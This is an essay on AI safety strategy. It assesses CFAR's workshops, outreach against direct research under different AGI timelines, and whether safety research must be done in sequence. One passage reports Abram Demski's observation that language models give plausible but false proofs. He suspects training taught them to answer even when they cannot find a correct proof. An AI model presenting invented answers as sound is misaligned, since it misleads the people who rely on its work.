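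Anyone could judge rationality training by whether its alumni became conventionally successful. One alumnus of a 2011 training camp had expected clear thinking to produce rationalist tycoons, professors, mayors and Olympians, whose success would attract more resources for teaching it. Five years later, the alumnus saw some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes working on problems where success can't be reliably recognised until it is too late. The alumnus thought it undeniable that the training could make awkward young engineers 10–20% more productive and improve their social lives, but had hoped for much more. Another commenter thought much of this concern was fair, but pointed to start-ups, the effective altruism movement and a change in how the world saw AI safety.

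### What the workshops changed

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, came closest to putting Christiano's idea into practice. From 2012 it ran workshops, usually four days long, on techniques for planning, noticing one's own errors and acting on one's goals.

The fullest data on participants come from CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*. CFAR asked everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week beforehand and another afterwards. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, fell by 0.17 standard deviations. This is a small improvement, which would take somebody from the middle of the group to about the 43rd percentile.

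The largest changes tended to be on measures that CFAR devised itself. The biggest was on a single question about whether participants' emotions mostly helped or hindered them in pursuing their goals. CFAR's workshops emphasise the value of emotions, so participants could have given a higher answer because they remembered the lesson, even if their emotions had not become more useful to them.

CFAR discussed four weaknesses in the design. Participants may give answers that sound good, and those who complete the second survey may differ from those who don't. Participants might also have improved over the same period without a workshop. The last weakness is regression to the mean. If people tend to book a workshop when they feel worse than usual, they will on average feel better later even without the workshop. If participants were on average just a sixth of a standard deviation more anxious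 than usual when they filled in the first survey, a return to normal would account for the whole improvement in neuroticism.

A control group would deal with most of this. CFAR considered comparing participants with LessWrong readers, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants, but decided against it for that study. CFAR had run a small randomised experiment in summer 2012, but a staff member later conceded that it should have shared the results once it had them. CFAR also interviewed participants about intellectual topics before the workshop and scored the answers for how well they reasoned. The interviews came closer than any questionnaire to measuring what Christiano's argument depends on. But the scores were unreliable and laborious to produce, so CFAR dropped the measure without collecting any data after the workshop.

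We can tell from the remaining evidence that participants described themselves somewhat more favourably after the workshop, but not how much of the change it caused, and we can tell very little about whether they reached truer conclusions. People can also know about an error and still make it. In the 2016 debate about CFAR, a commenter retold a story by Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. Kahneman's team was writing a textbook on judgement and guessed that it would take about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight. The commenter concluded that teachers of rationality fail to improve anyone's rationality. Another commenter called that much too strong,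 since knowing about the fallacy might make people less prone to it without making them immune. A third argued that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a lot of money teaching software companies.

### How people say they came into the field

Changes in what people do matter more here than changes in their character. CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni, starting in May 2016, to count those whose expected impact on the world had risen because of their involvement, and interviewed some who seemed to be doing especially valuable work. One reader read the report as identifying 159 alumni with increased expected impact, and about 22 doing very high-impact work whose path CFAR had affected. The reader asked whether "affected" was based on anything more than the alumni's own word. CFAR had acknowledged that it was tricky to guess what alumni would have done without CFAR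 and which part of their involvement had made the difference.

The same reader asked whether the number of people who had moved into AI careers was supposed to measure how well CFAR taught rationality. It measures that poorly, because friendships, job offers and being around people worried about AI could all move someone into an AI career. CFAR (2017) also published case studies of alumni working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), particularly AI safety, and compared each career with a guess at how it would have gone without CFAR. The studies help show how CFAR might have an effect, but they can't show how often it does, because CFAR chose alumni who were already doing relevant work.

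The most impressive example of CFAR's possible influence is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both attended CFAR workshops before helping to found the institute and organise a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference brought together leading AI researchers and Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million for AI safety. According to a commenter on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), the institute also relied on many volunteers whom CFAR had inspired. If CFAR made even a modest difference to the institute and the conference, that may have mattered more than everything in the surveys. Tallinn was worried about AI before CFAR existed, so the workshops can't have caused his concern, but they may have helped him find collaborators.

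Rationality material has reached people who went on to work on the long-term future. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, surveyed roughly 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work in this area, and asked what had brought them there. Their answers included LessWrong, courses, friends, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky whose hero applies the scientific method to magic.

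The novel's share of the credit is harder to measure. Suppose 20 of 200 survey respondents name it as an influence. Many other readers went into banking or medicine, and the survey covers only people who entered the field, so it can't show whether readers are more likely to enter than similar people who didn't read the book. Influences also overlap. If none of the 20 would have entered without both the novel and a friend who worked on AI safety, counting each influence separately would credit 20 entrants to the novel and another 20 to friends, for a total of 40. A funder who added up such credits would overestimate what another round of outreach would achieve.

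Outreach to AI specialists left clearer evidence of its results, even within CFAR. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a wiki, records that CFAR ran a three-week summer programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) in July 2015. The programme was apparently "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". That year the Future of Life Institute also recommended a $111,757 grant for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, or about $2,500 a student.

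Such programmes can succeed even if they recruit very few people. An organiser of one three-week programme thought the default result was that a few participants would be nudged slightly towards AI alignment research. The organiser wrote that it would be a resounding success if at least one very talented person became an alignment researcher who otherwise would not have. If ten staff each spent a month on the programme, one such researcher would mean k = 1.2, four times the value assumed for most of the examples above. It is hard to know whether that person would have become a researcher anyway, and an organiser who has spent three weeks with the participants and wants the programme to work isn't the ideal judge.

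### CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR had never been entirely neutral about causes. One of its leaders later recalled wanting the curriculum to include Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs by the rules of probability) because it seemed to help people follow the argument about AI risk. Concern about AI had also influenced whom CFAR admitted, although the main workshops contained no AI material.

On 3 December 2016, CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) that CFAR would try to improve how people in the relatively small groups working on existential risk think, alone and together. She named three audiences: people in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to understand how thinking works. CFAR suspected that these people could do the most for humanity's survival per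 dollar it spent.

Her main reason was about where the shortage lay. She thought that the quality of collective thinking held back AI safety more than the number of people who endorsed it did. Making AI safe is a research problem, and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." CFAR would therefore go on teaching general skills rather than its own current views on AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate somebody's probability forecasts are, and contrasted it with "signal boosting", or getting more people to repeat one's opinions. (A lower Brier score is better, as a commenter pointed out, so boosting it would make the forecasts worse.)

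Timelines played little visible part in Salamon's argument. She gave no date for AGI, saying only that it would be an enormously big deal if somebody invented it at some point. Her argument would be much the same for AGI in 2030 or 2080. Outreach to people already working on AI does have an advantage if AGI comes early, because they need no career change and any improvement in their thinking can have an effect almost at once.

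The announcement disappointed several supporters. Some of them thought the great importance of AI safety was exactly why CFAR should stay neutral, because a neutral organisation would attract people put off by talk of AI. A comment on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* supports their argument. A participant in a May workshop wrote that CFAR's apparent separation from MIRI was part of the reason for attending. This person was sceptical of much of MIRI's work and embarrassed by AI safety's image. Christiano had predicted that kind of embarrassment in 2011.

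Another commenter worried that people would feel pressure to accept the community's consensus that AI safety is important, when the point was to get them to think the question through. This commenter would have preferred to leave CFAR as it was and start a new organisation for reasoning about AI. In the comments on Salamon's follow-up, a donor made the related objection that if CFAR's staff taught and socialised mostly with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to find and promote only ways of thinking that supported the worry. The donor thought this would be hard to notice because progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than, for example, the global average temperature, so no one could easily tell CFAR that it was failing to make AI safer.

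The donor didn't mind half of CFAR's work being about AI, but objected to AI taking up all of it. Running four seminars a quarter for AI researchers instead of two might reduce the risk a little faster, the donor argued, but CFAR would lose whatever it could learn from people with other interests. The donor expected the change to increase AI risk on balance, and planned to stop giving. Someone else said they would no longer give "even 1 cent". A defender replied that counting seminars missed the main benefit, which was that people who know they are all committed to AI safety can make plans that depend on each other. The defender thought this was much harder in an organisation that presents itself as neutral.

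Salamon tried to keep some of what supporters had valued. CFAR would tell students what they would want to know, even where it thought the information misleading, and would not use any method that would work less well if students knew about it. She also admitted that she had handled the matter badly with two colleagues, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation.

CFAR's promise was a good one, but it couldn't fully resolve the worry about consensus. Even when a teacher presents every argument fairly, the other guests, the donors and the dinner conversation can all favour one conclusion. The change also made CFAR less useful as a test of the 2011 idea, because an alumnus of the new programmes working on AI safety was hardly evidence that good reasoners come to it on their own.

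The general workshops continued, partly to support an independent community and partly because CFAR needed the fees. *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* describes five introductory workshops between February and May 2017, in which twelve newly trained instructors practised teaching before running a workshop by themselves in Seattle. CFAR told potential donors that its benefit seemed almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could run, because those could focus on AI. The introductory workshops stopped around the start of the pandemic, and CFAR announced new ones in 2025 after about five years of little activity.

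### Shorter timelines and general outreach

*"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (Raemon, 2018) describes how one member of the LessWrong community changed his mind about AI timelines. In 2016 he thought AGI might be anywhere from 25 to 100 years away. By 2018 he found ten years plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. He admitted that an embarrassing share of this came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and that they might have been copying one another. So even in a community devoted to independent reasoning, a belief as important as the date of AGI could spread largely through trust.

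Organisations that had recruited for effective altruism in general also moved towards AI. In 2023, members of a working group rated how far resources should shift from outreach about effective altruism towards outreach about particular causes. On a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant a complete switch, most answers fell between 6 and 8, though one person chose 3. According to *Update on cause area focus working group*, the members agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should replace one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI, mainly for what everyone would learn from it.

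After more than a decade of advising people on careers across many causes, 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its main reason was that it thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. Its existing material on other problems would stay online.

A small extension of the earlier model shows why the arrival date of AGI can matter so much for this choice. Suppose a year of general outreach brings in one person, because a broad message appeals to more people, and 40% of those people eventually do AI safety work, starting after six years. A year of targeted outreach brings in 0.3 people, who start after one year. If AGI is T years away, general outreach yields 0.4 × (T − 6) research-years on AI safety once T is above six, and targeted outreach yields 0.3 × (T − 1). At ten years, general outreach yields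 1.6 research-years and targeted outreach yields 2.7. The two are equal at 21 years, and at thirty years general outreach leads by 9.6 to 8.7.

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. General outreach starts late, so it needs more recruits who end up in AI safety and enough time to catch up. With these numbers, it would never catch up if fewer than 30% of its recruits moved into AI safety. Someone who also values what the other recruits do for global health or animal welfare might favour general outreach even on a fairly short timeline.

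Raemon's own history suggests that the delay can be long. He wrote that it took him five years to become someone who could consider the problem seriously, and that for the first couple of years it was very important to think without pressure or feeling obligated. If someone who discovers rationality at the end of 2026 takes as long as he did and then needs a year to retrain, they would start work at the end of 2032, a couple of months after the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system. Telling that person to hurry might not help if Raemon is right that the slow, unpressured period was necessary.

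### When nobody knows the right plan

There is still a case for building general skill when timelines are short. Raemon expected AGI much sooner than he once had, but still advised readers to develop their ability to think, so that another hour spent on a problem would leave them less confused. His post also reports the views of Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch thought people should put their time and savings into becoming useful before donating the last of their spare money. He was struggling to delegate complicated work because few people had an up-to-date understanding of both the technical issues and how organisations work.

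Plans can also go out of date. Someone who trained for the Friendly AI research of 2011, which was largely mathematical and philosophical, would have needed to learn a lot of machine learning to work on the systems that companies built. A recruit who can notice such a change and adapt is more useful than one who has learned a single research programme, and a short timeline may leave time for only one or two changes of direction.

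Judging other people's plans may be less than half of the skill, though. In the debate about CFAR's announcement, Alyssa Vance suggested that people around CFAR needed more practice at coming up with ideas. She described a friend who had proposed founding a new country by hauling nuclear power plants to Antarctica to melt the ice. She thought the idea was stupid, but about six months later the friend devised and carried out a profitable business plan. Salamon called the suggestion interesting. If Vance was right, a course that mainly teaches people to spot errors may produce good critics of existing AI safety work but far fewer people who find important problems that everyone has missed.

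Other critics doubted that general thinking skills transfer well. One argued that knowledge of a subject matters much more than generic thinking skill, and that AI safety would gain more if AI researchers worked with specialists in ethics and philosophy of mind, as doctors work with philosophers in medical ethics. A defender of CFAR replied that clever researchers can still avoid an unwelcome conclusion, for example that their own work is dangerous. The critic answered that safety researchers have a similar motive to believe that the danger is real. Both motives exist, and neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. General training in noticing one's own motives might therefore help people on either side, if somebody can show that it works.

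General movements may also be worth keeping alive for their own sake. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* argued that AI safety takes over community building for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to the commenter, someone who wants people to think about the long-term future has to aim at that directly, and general effective altruism groups do it better because no single cause dominates them. The argument has some force even if AGI comes soon, because people will still have to decide what to do with it. But a group founded now would need to mature in time to influence those decisions.

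Choosing between general and targeted outreach means deciding both whom to teach and what to teach them. A short timeline is a strong reason to choose an audience that can act soon, but a much weaker reason to teach that audience a fixed set of opinions about AI. CFAR's 2016 plan was to teach general skills to people already close to the problem, which makes more sense under short timelines than either general workshops for the public or a campaign to spread one research programme. If such teaching raised the output of twenty working researchers by 10%, it would add two research-years every year, starting almost immediately. The evidence for such a gain is one alumnus's impression of what happened to young engineers.

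### The 2011 case, fifteen years on

People reached by rationality outreach in 2011 have had time to finish a degree, change careers and do years of research, so AGI did not arrive too soon for that outreach to matter. To that extent Christiano's forecast was a good guide, and anyone who dismissed outreach then because they thought AGI was imminent would have been wrong.

His hope that outreach would keep growing exponentially fared worse. CFAR's workshops reached a fairly small and unusual group, and the growth of effective altruism slowed well before the recent progress in AI. Nobody found an obstruction that stops rationality from spreading altogether, or a way to teach it to very large numbers of people. Later posts that link back to CFAR's announcement include one from 2017 titled as a post-mortem and one from 2022 whose title mentions thoughts on why CFAR "didn't get farther".

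Christiano was probably right that Friendly AI research couldn't establish the movement's credibility in 2011, but that is much less true now. Machine-learning conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year, and reviewers outside the movement can check their methods and results. A group that recruits for AI safety in 2026 can therefore point to members whose work outsiders respect, as the commenter in his thread wanted. Concern about AI also became respectable sooner than his argument suggested. By the time Salamon made her announcement, she could cite *The Economist*, Barack Obama and an open letter with eight thousand signatures, although the participant from the May workshop was still embarrassed.

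The central claim, that better reasoners will find the most important work, remains largely untested. Many people who spent time on LessWrong or at CFAR did end up in AI safety, and if AI is as important as they believe, they chose well. But Yudkowsky was already worried about AI when he founded LessWrong and wrote the novel, and CFAR's leaders shared the concern from early on, so their influence may explain the choice better than improved reasoning does. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to train people well away from anyone who talked about AI and then see what they chose to work on.

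Christiano's own career fits both explanations. When a reader of his 2011 post asked why he had chosen Friendly AI research over outreach, he answered that he had made no commitments and wasn't doing much of that research. He later led alignment research at OpenAI. He may have ended up there because he thinks clearly and cares about the future, or because he had discussed Friendly AI on LessWrong in 2011.

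## Direct research: what early work can achieve

The break-even formula gives every year of research the same value, whether it is done twenty years before AGI or in the final year. In practice, early research may address a problem that never comes up, or it may be groundwork that everybody later depends on. This affects the comparison with outreach, because recruits do their research later than the recruiter could have.

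### Why Ord wanted most direct research to wait

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described someone who considers AI the largest risk to humanity's survival and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. She couldn't be blamed for not foreseeing this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Ord called this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help, so other things being equal, a year of work is worth more the later it is done.

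Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early improves everything that follows. A degree, better habits or political influence is worth more to someone who has many years left to use it. Raising money and building a movement also benefit from an early start, because money can earn interest and supporters can find other supporters. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until growth levelled off. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

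In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord drew different conclusions for different kinds of labour because some results are more flexible than others. Money, advocates and political influence can be used for whatever final steps turn out to be needed, whereas a safety method for one design of AI is of little use if people build another. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended more of the general work over the following decade and more research on specific risks in the decades after.

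Ord thought early research could show whether a risk was credible, make the subject respectable in universities, and give a movement something concrete to gather around. One reader took this further, arguing that a movement attracts people who like what it does, so doing research would bring in people who like research rather than people who like discussion. The reader added that people learn things by trying that they don't learn by planning, and that those who save their effort for later may have lost interest by then.

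Another reader thought early researchers had an advantage because they do a larger share of a small field's work. Someone replied that early researchers also solve the easiest problems and leave harder ones for others, so the effects cancel out. That seems right if the others arrive in time. If AGI comes before the field has grown, nobody else would have solved the easiest problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt later included this possibility in a model of when to work on risks.

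Ord's advice depended on the forecasts of the time. A survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among leading researchers, so he planned for 25 to 35 years. In a 2026 conversation, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said he thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away. The decade he had set aside for general work ended in 2024. He had expected the best career advice to shift towards specialist technical work over the coming decades. By his reasoning, that shift should now come sooner.

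As a rough estimate, suppose research loses value at a steady rate the earlier it is done, and work done thirty years before AGI keeps a tenth of its value. The loss is then about 7% a year, so research done twelve years before AGI keeps about 40% of its value, and research done five years before keeps about 68%. This loss also somewhat favors outreach, since recruits do their research closer to AGI. With k = 0.3, the break-even horizon falls from 4.3 to 3.8 years for outreach to engineers, and from 11.3 to 9.7 years for outreach to first-year students.

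### Ten steps of two years each

Some research has to start early, even when it's hard to foresee what will be useful, because its steps must be done in order. Suppose making AGI safe depends on a ten-step proof, where each step takes two years and needs the result of the one before. The proof would take twenty years. A hundred mathematicians could check each step more carefully or try several approaches at once, but they couldn't begin step six until someone had finished step five.

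Suppose a proof takes twenty years of work that can't be divided among people. A mathematician who starts now finishes in year twenty. If the mathematician instead recruits first-year undergraduates who need eight years of training, they finish in year twenty-eight, however many there are. If AGI arrives between those dates, only the early start helps. This is why Christiano made an exception for "very non-parallelizable" research in *Timescales Matter*. Serial work can therefore favour immediate research even on a long timeline. Someone certain that AGI is 25 years away would still need the proof to be started within five years, before the recruits finish training.

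Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, calculated the value of such a head start in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). If a plan would prevent an AGI catastrophe, starting it at time s₁ instead of s₂ lowers the probability of catastrophe by

$$\int_0^\infty f_X(t)\,\left[F_A(t+s_2)-F_A(t+s_1)\right]dt$$

where f_X(t) is the probability density of the plan taking t years, and F_A gives the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. For each possible length of the plan, one takes the chance that AGI arrives after the early finish but before the late one, and then averages over the lengths. A good approximation is the number of years saved times the yearly probability of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish.

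His worked example resembles the proof. It assumes that nothing useful can happen for twenty years, because the plan relies on people with enhanced intelligence. Those people then work through ten stages in sequence, each taking two years on average, while AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Starting in five years instead of ten lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, and starting in ten instead of twenty lowers it by 3.2. Without the initial twenty-year wait, having researchers start the ten stages now instead of in eight years, when the students would be ready, lowers it by about 13 points.

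Those 13 points are an upper limit. Benson-Tilsen assumed that the plan would work and that catastrophe was certain without it, and said that readers should scale the results down. The figure is also the gain from a whole research programme, and it applies only if nobody else would have started that programme.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he didn't know how to weigh an early start against the risk of working on the wrong problem. That risk grows with the number of steps in a chain of research. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of turning out to be irrelevant, the chance that all ten are relevant is only about 35%.

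### Is safety research more serial than AI research?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the most likely reason for failure was how much of the research needed for Friendly AI has to be done in sequence, especially the work on a theory of how an AI can improve itself while staying stable. Other AI developers could assemble a system from many pieces and rely more on computing power, so they would gain more from extra people and money. He therefore suspected that slower economic growth would help, and preferred a world in which unfriendly AI arrives by default in 2055 to one in which it arrives in 2035. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought would have very little effect and often be risky.

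Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives 1. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, Friendly AI researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then, so growth doesn't change how far behind they are. It does shorten the time in which something else could help them catch up. Yudkowsky pointed out that the movement behind this research was growing faster than the economy.

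Christiano replied that the argument depended on five claims, including that the choice between Friendly and unfriendly AI decides how well the future goes, and that a 1% boost to the economy noticeably affects how parallel AI research is. He didn't see how anyone could give any of the five more than a 50% chance, and he gave all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost anything look improbable, even a past event such as the moon landing, by splitting it into enough conditions, ignoring other routes to the same result, and forgetting that later conditions become more likely once the earlier ones hold. Five independent claims with a 50% chance each have about a 3% chance of all being true, but if the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance given those before it, that rises to about 20%.

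Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, granted the other assumptions and disputed the effect of growth. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she argued that if the economy grows without much growth in population, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, and the work becomes less parallel. She compared this to slowing down time. Her argument holds if growth speeds up the slow part of the research. Better tools might cut each step of the proof from two years to one, but a self-driving car won't help much if the mathematician is waiting for a good idea. (AI systems that do research themselves could help far more.)

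The choice between outreach and research depends partly on whether safety research is short of people or short of time. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that time is the scarce resource. He was answering researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the long pieces, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange. The long pieces need only four people, so recruiting thousands more wouldn't make up for starting too late.

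Soares considered studying the behaviour of AI systems mostly parallel work, because many people can observe them at once, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly serial work. In his reading of history, technical fields often build on slightly bad concepts until a new generation is trained enough to understand the problem and young enough to approach it differently. A field that needs three such changes of generation can't finish in five years, however important it has become.

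On this account, though, training students is a step in the chain, since each round needs people who didn't invent the old concepts. Christiano's exception treats serial research as an alternative to outreach, but if Soares is right about history, a field with many steps ahead of it needs some of both early on.

His readers raised several objections. One was that his examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once somebody had invented the framework. Another reader thought a practical craft of alignment might be good enough without a full theory, because if AI progressed slowly enough, people could use each aligned system to help align the next.

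A third reader pointed out that some research can't begin until more capable AI exists. For example, people can't interpret the patterns that small image-recognition networks learn to detect in handwritten digits, but they can mostly interpret those that much larger networks learn to detect in photographs. This is the strongest objection to starting early. If the second step of a project needs a system that nobody will build for fifteen years, finishing the first step in 2026 instead of 2036 gains nothing.

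Nobody has measured how much safety research has to be done in sequence, and researchers may only find out by trying. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, work that takes twenty years of sequential steps won't be finished even if it starts now, so its length is a reason to seek more time rather than a reason to begin it. The length favors starting immediately mainly for people who think AGI is a few decades away, who might otherwise have felt free to recruit first.

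### When the kind of AI changes

The theoretical work of the early 2010s shows how research can end up hard to apply to the systems people build. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky wanted to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Christiano was developing probabilistic metamathematics, the study of how a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Results like these were attractive because they didn't depend on how people would eventually build AI, which nobody knew at the time. But companies went on to train large neural networks on text, and a theorem about an idealised reasoner is hard to turn into a way of controlling such a network.

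Among the researchers from that period, Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and moved to aligning language models at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to work on human intelligence (*Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, 2025). In 2026 he wrote that he regretted not starting this work a decade earlier, "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem".

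Neither career is clear evidence of whether the early theory was useful. Christiano's mathematical training may have helped him at OpenAI even if his results from 2013 didn't. Benson-Tilsen's regret comes mainly from thinking alignment is too hard for people of ordinary intelligence, and he would presumably think so even if companies had built a different kind of AI. The theory's aim is also easy to misjudge. A reader of Soares's post said that "provable alignment" would achieve little beyond toy problems. Someone replied that theoretical work is mostly an attempt to work out how alignment could function at all, and that hardly any of it is an attempt to prove a system safe.

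Researchers who work on today's models can at least see when they are wrong. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes asking language models for proofs of new theorems. The models usually produced plausible-looking proofs with basic errors, often assuming the thing to be proved, and the errors were harder to spot in newer models. He suspects that training has taught the models to give people an answer even when they can't find a correct one. A researcher can test this by changing the training and checking whether false proofs become rarer, whereas no such test existed for the Friendly AI research of 2011.

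Work on current models can go out of date too. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes two big changes of method within about four years. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added training on human feedback to a model that had learned to continue text. Reasoning models, which are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, followed in September 2024. A safety result about text prediction from 2021 might still hold for a reasoning model, but researchers would have to test it again.

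How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. AGI built in 2028 would probably resemble the models of 2026, so research on those models has a good chance of being relevant. If AGI takes another thirty years, the 2026 models may be as different from it as the theories of 2013 were from ChatGPT. A short timeline therefore weakens Ord's reason for delaying direct research, and it also leaves less time for delay. On a long timeline, general theory might stay useful longer than work on a particular model, but only if it can eventually be applied to a real system.

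Research on current models may also make AGI arrive sooner. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* observed that some methods for supervising AI on difficult tasks make the AI more capable, and asked whether such work was good on balance. Another reader thought that effects on the arrival date often mattered less than other effects, such as changing the attitudes of the people who will develop AI. Those who accept Soares's 25-year pieces should worry a great deal about the date. For those who expect to align AGI with methods they can test on its immediate predecessors, finding a method that works might justify losing a month.

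### The newcomer's delay

An experienced researcher can start useful work this month, while a newcomer has to train first. Christiano joined OpenAI about six years after his 2011 post, but his work on probabilistic metamathematics grew out of a workshop in November 2012, less than two years after the post. A gifted mathematics student could contribute quickly to a theoretical field, but a student who wants to improve the training of large language models may need engineering experience and an employer with a lot of computing power.

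Suppose a newcomer and an experienced researcher both choose direct research, but the newcomer needs five years before they can contribute. If AGI is eight years away, the newcomer provides three years of research and the experienced researcher eight. If AGI is four years away, the newcomer provides none and the experienced researcher four.

The delay also changes how much research the field loses to outreach. If an experienced researcher spends this year recruiting, the field loses a year of research now. If a newcomer spends this year recruiting, their training starts a year later, and the field loses their last year of research before AGI. If AGI would have arrived during their training anyway, the field loses no research.

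Suppose an experienced researcher and a newcomer with a five-year delay could both recruit engineers with k = 0.3 and L = 1. If AGI is four years away, a year of recruiting yields 0.9 research-years. That is slightly less than the one research-year the experienced researcher gives up, but the newcomer gives up nothing, because AGI would arrive before they could start research. If AGI is ten years away, recruiting yields 2.7 research-years and each of them gives up one. The newcomer loses the year closest to AGI, which on Ord's reasoning is worth the most, unless AI systems are doing most of the research by then. Newcomers are probably also worse at convincing engineers to change career, so their k may be well below 0.3. Even so, an undergraduate who expects AGI within four years would probably achieve nothing by training to be a researcher.

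### Projects that take decades

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same delay. He argued that nobody will solve alignment within five years, so if AGI comes that soon, everyone dies. He thought many people couldn't help in that case, and that they should stop worrying about it and work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years.

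His forecast made this advice easier to give. He put the probability of AGI at 3–10% over the next ten to fifteen years and 40–45% over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. He called these numbers little better than guesses. He expected AGI to come late because he thought it probably needs several more major ideas about intelligence, each building on earlier ones, and that extra researchers can barely speed up such a sequence. He applied the argument about serial work to AI development itself, where Yudkowsky had expected it to matter less.

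He also made an argument that doesn't depend on his dates. Suppose ten funders all believe, correctly, that projects which pay off within ten years are the best use of the next million dollars, and each gives a million to a fast project. By the time the tenth funder decides, the best fast projects may have all the money they can use, while a promising thirty-year project still has none. The overall mix is then bad even though each decision looked sensible. Researchers stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, so funders see few good ones and conclude that they aren't missing much.

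Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of eggs, sperm or embryos, which he hopes will produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment or avoid disaster another way. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within fifteen years, because the children would still be growing up. He doubts that methods for enhancing adults would be much faster, because each experiment on adult brains might take months or years and researchers would need to run many in sequence.

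His main calculation concerns work that would save the world in forty years instead of fifty. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, finishing ten years sooner lowers the probability of extinction by about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, which implies a median under seven years away, the reduction is still about one point. He adds that if governments pause AI development, finishing a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He also asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on accelerating human intelligence amplification.

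The 5% figure assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, but a broad forecast gives a similar result. Ord's distribution puts 40% of its probability between 12 and 100 years from now, or about 4.5 points per decade if spread evenly. On the distribution Kokotajlo held in March, only about 10% of the probability lies beyond 25 years, so a rescue in year forty would come too late in more than nine cases out of ten. Benson-Tilsen's median of 2075 is later than every median in the forecasts from 2026, including the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050.

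He still disputes confident short timelines. In the debate with Demski, he argued that AI's rapid progress comes largely from human data and doesn't show that the systems can form new concepts for themselves. Demski replied that AI could speed up AI research before it matched people at everything, and that companies had already changed their methods when the old ones hit their limits. Demski also admitted that his median depended heavily on whom he had last talked to. It was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and only a few years away after Kokotajlo. If other people's forecasts shift as easily, funders are right not to commit everything to one date.

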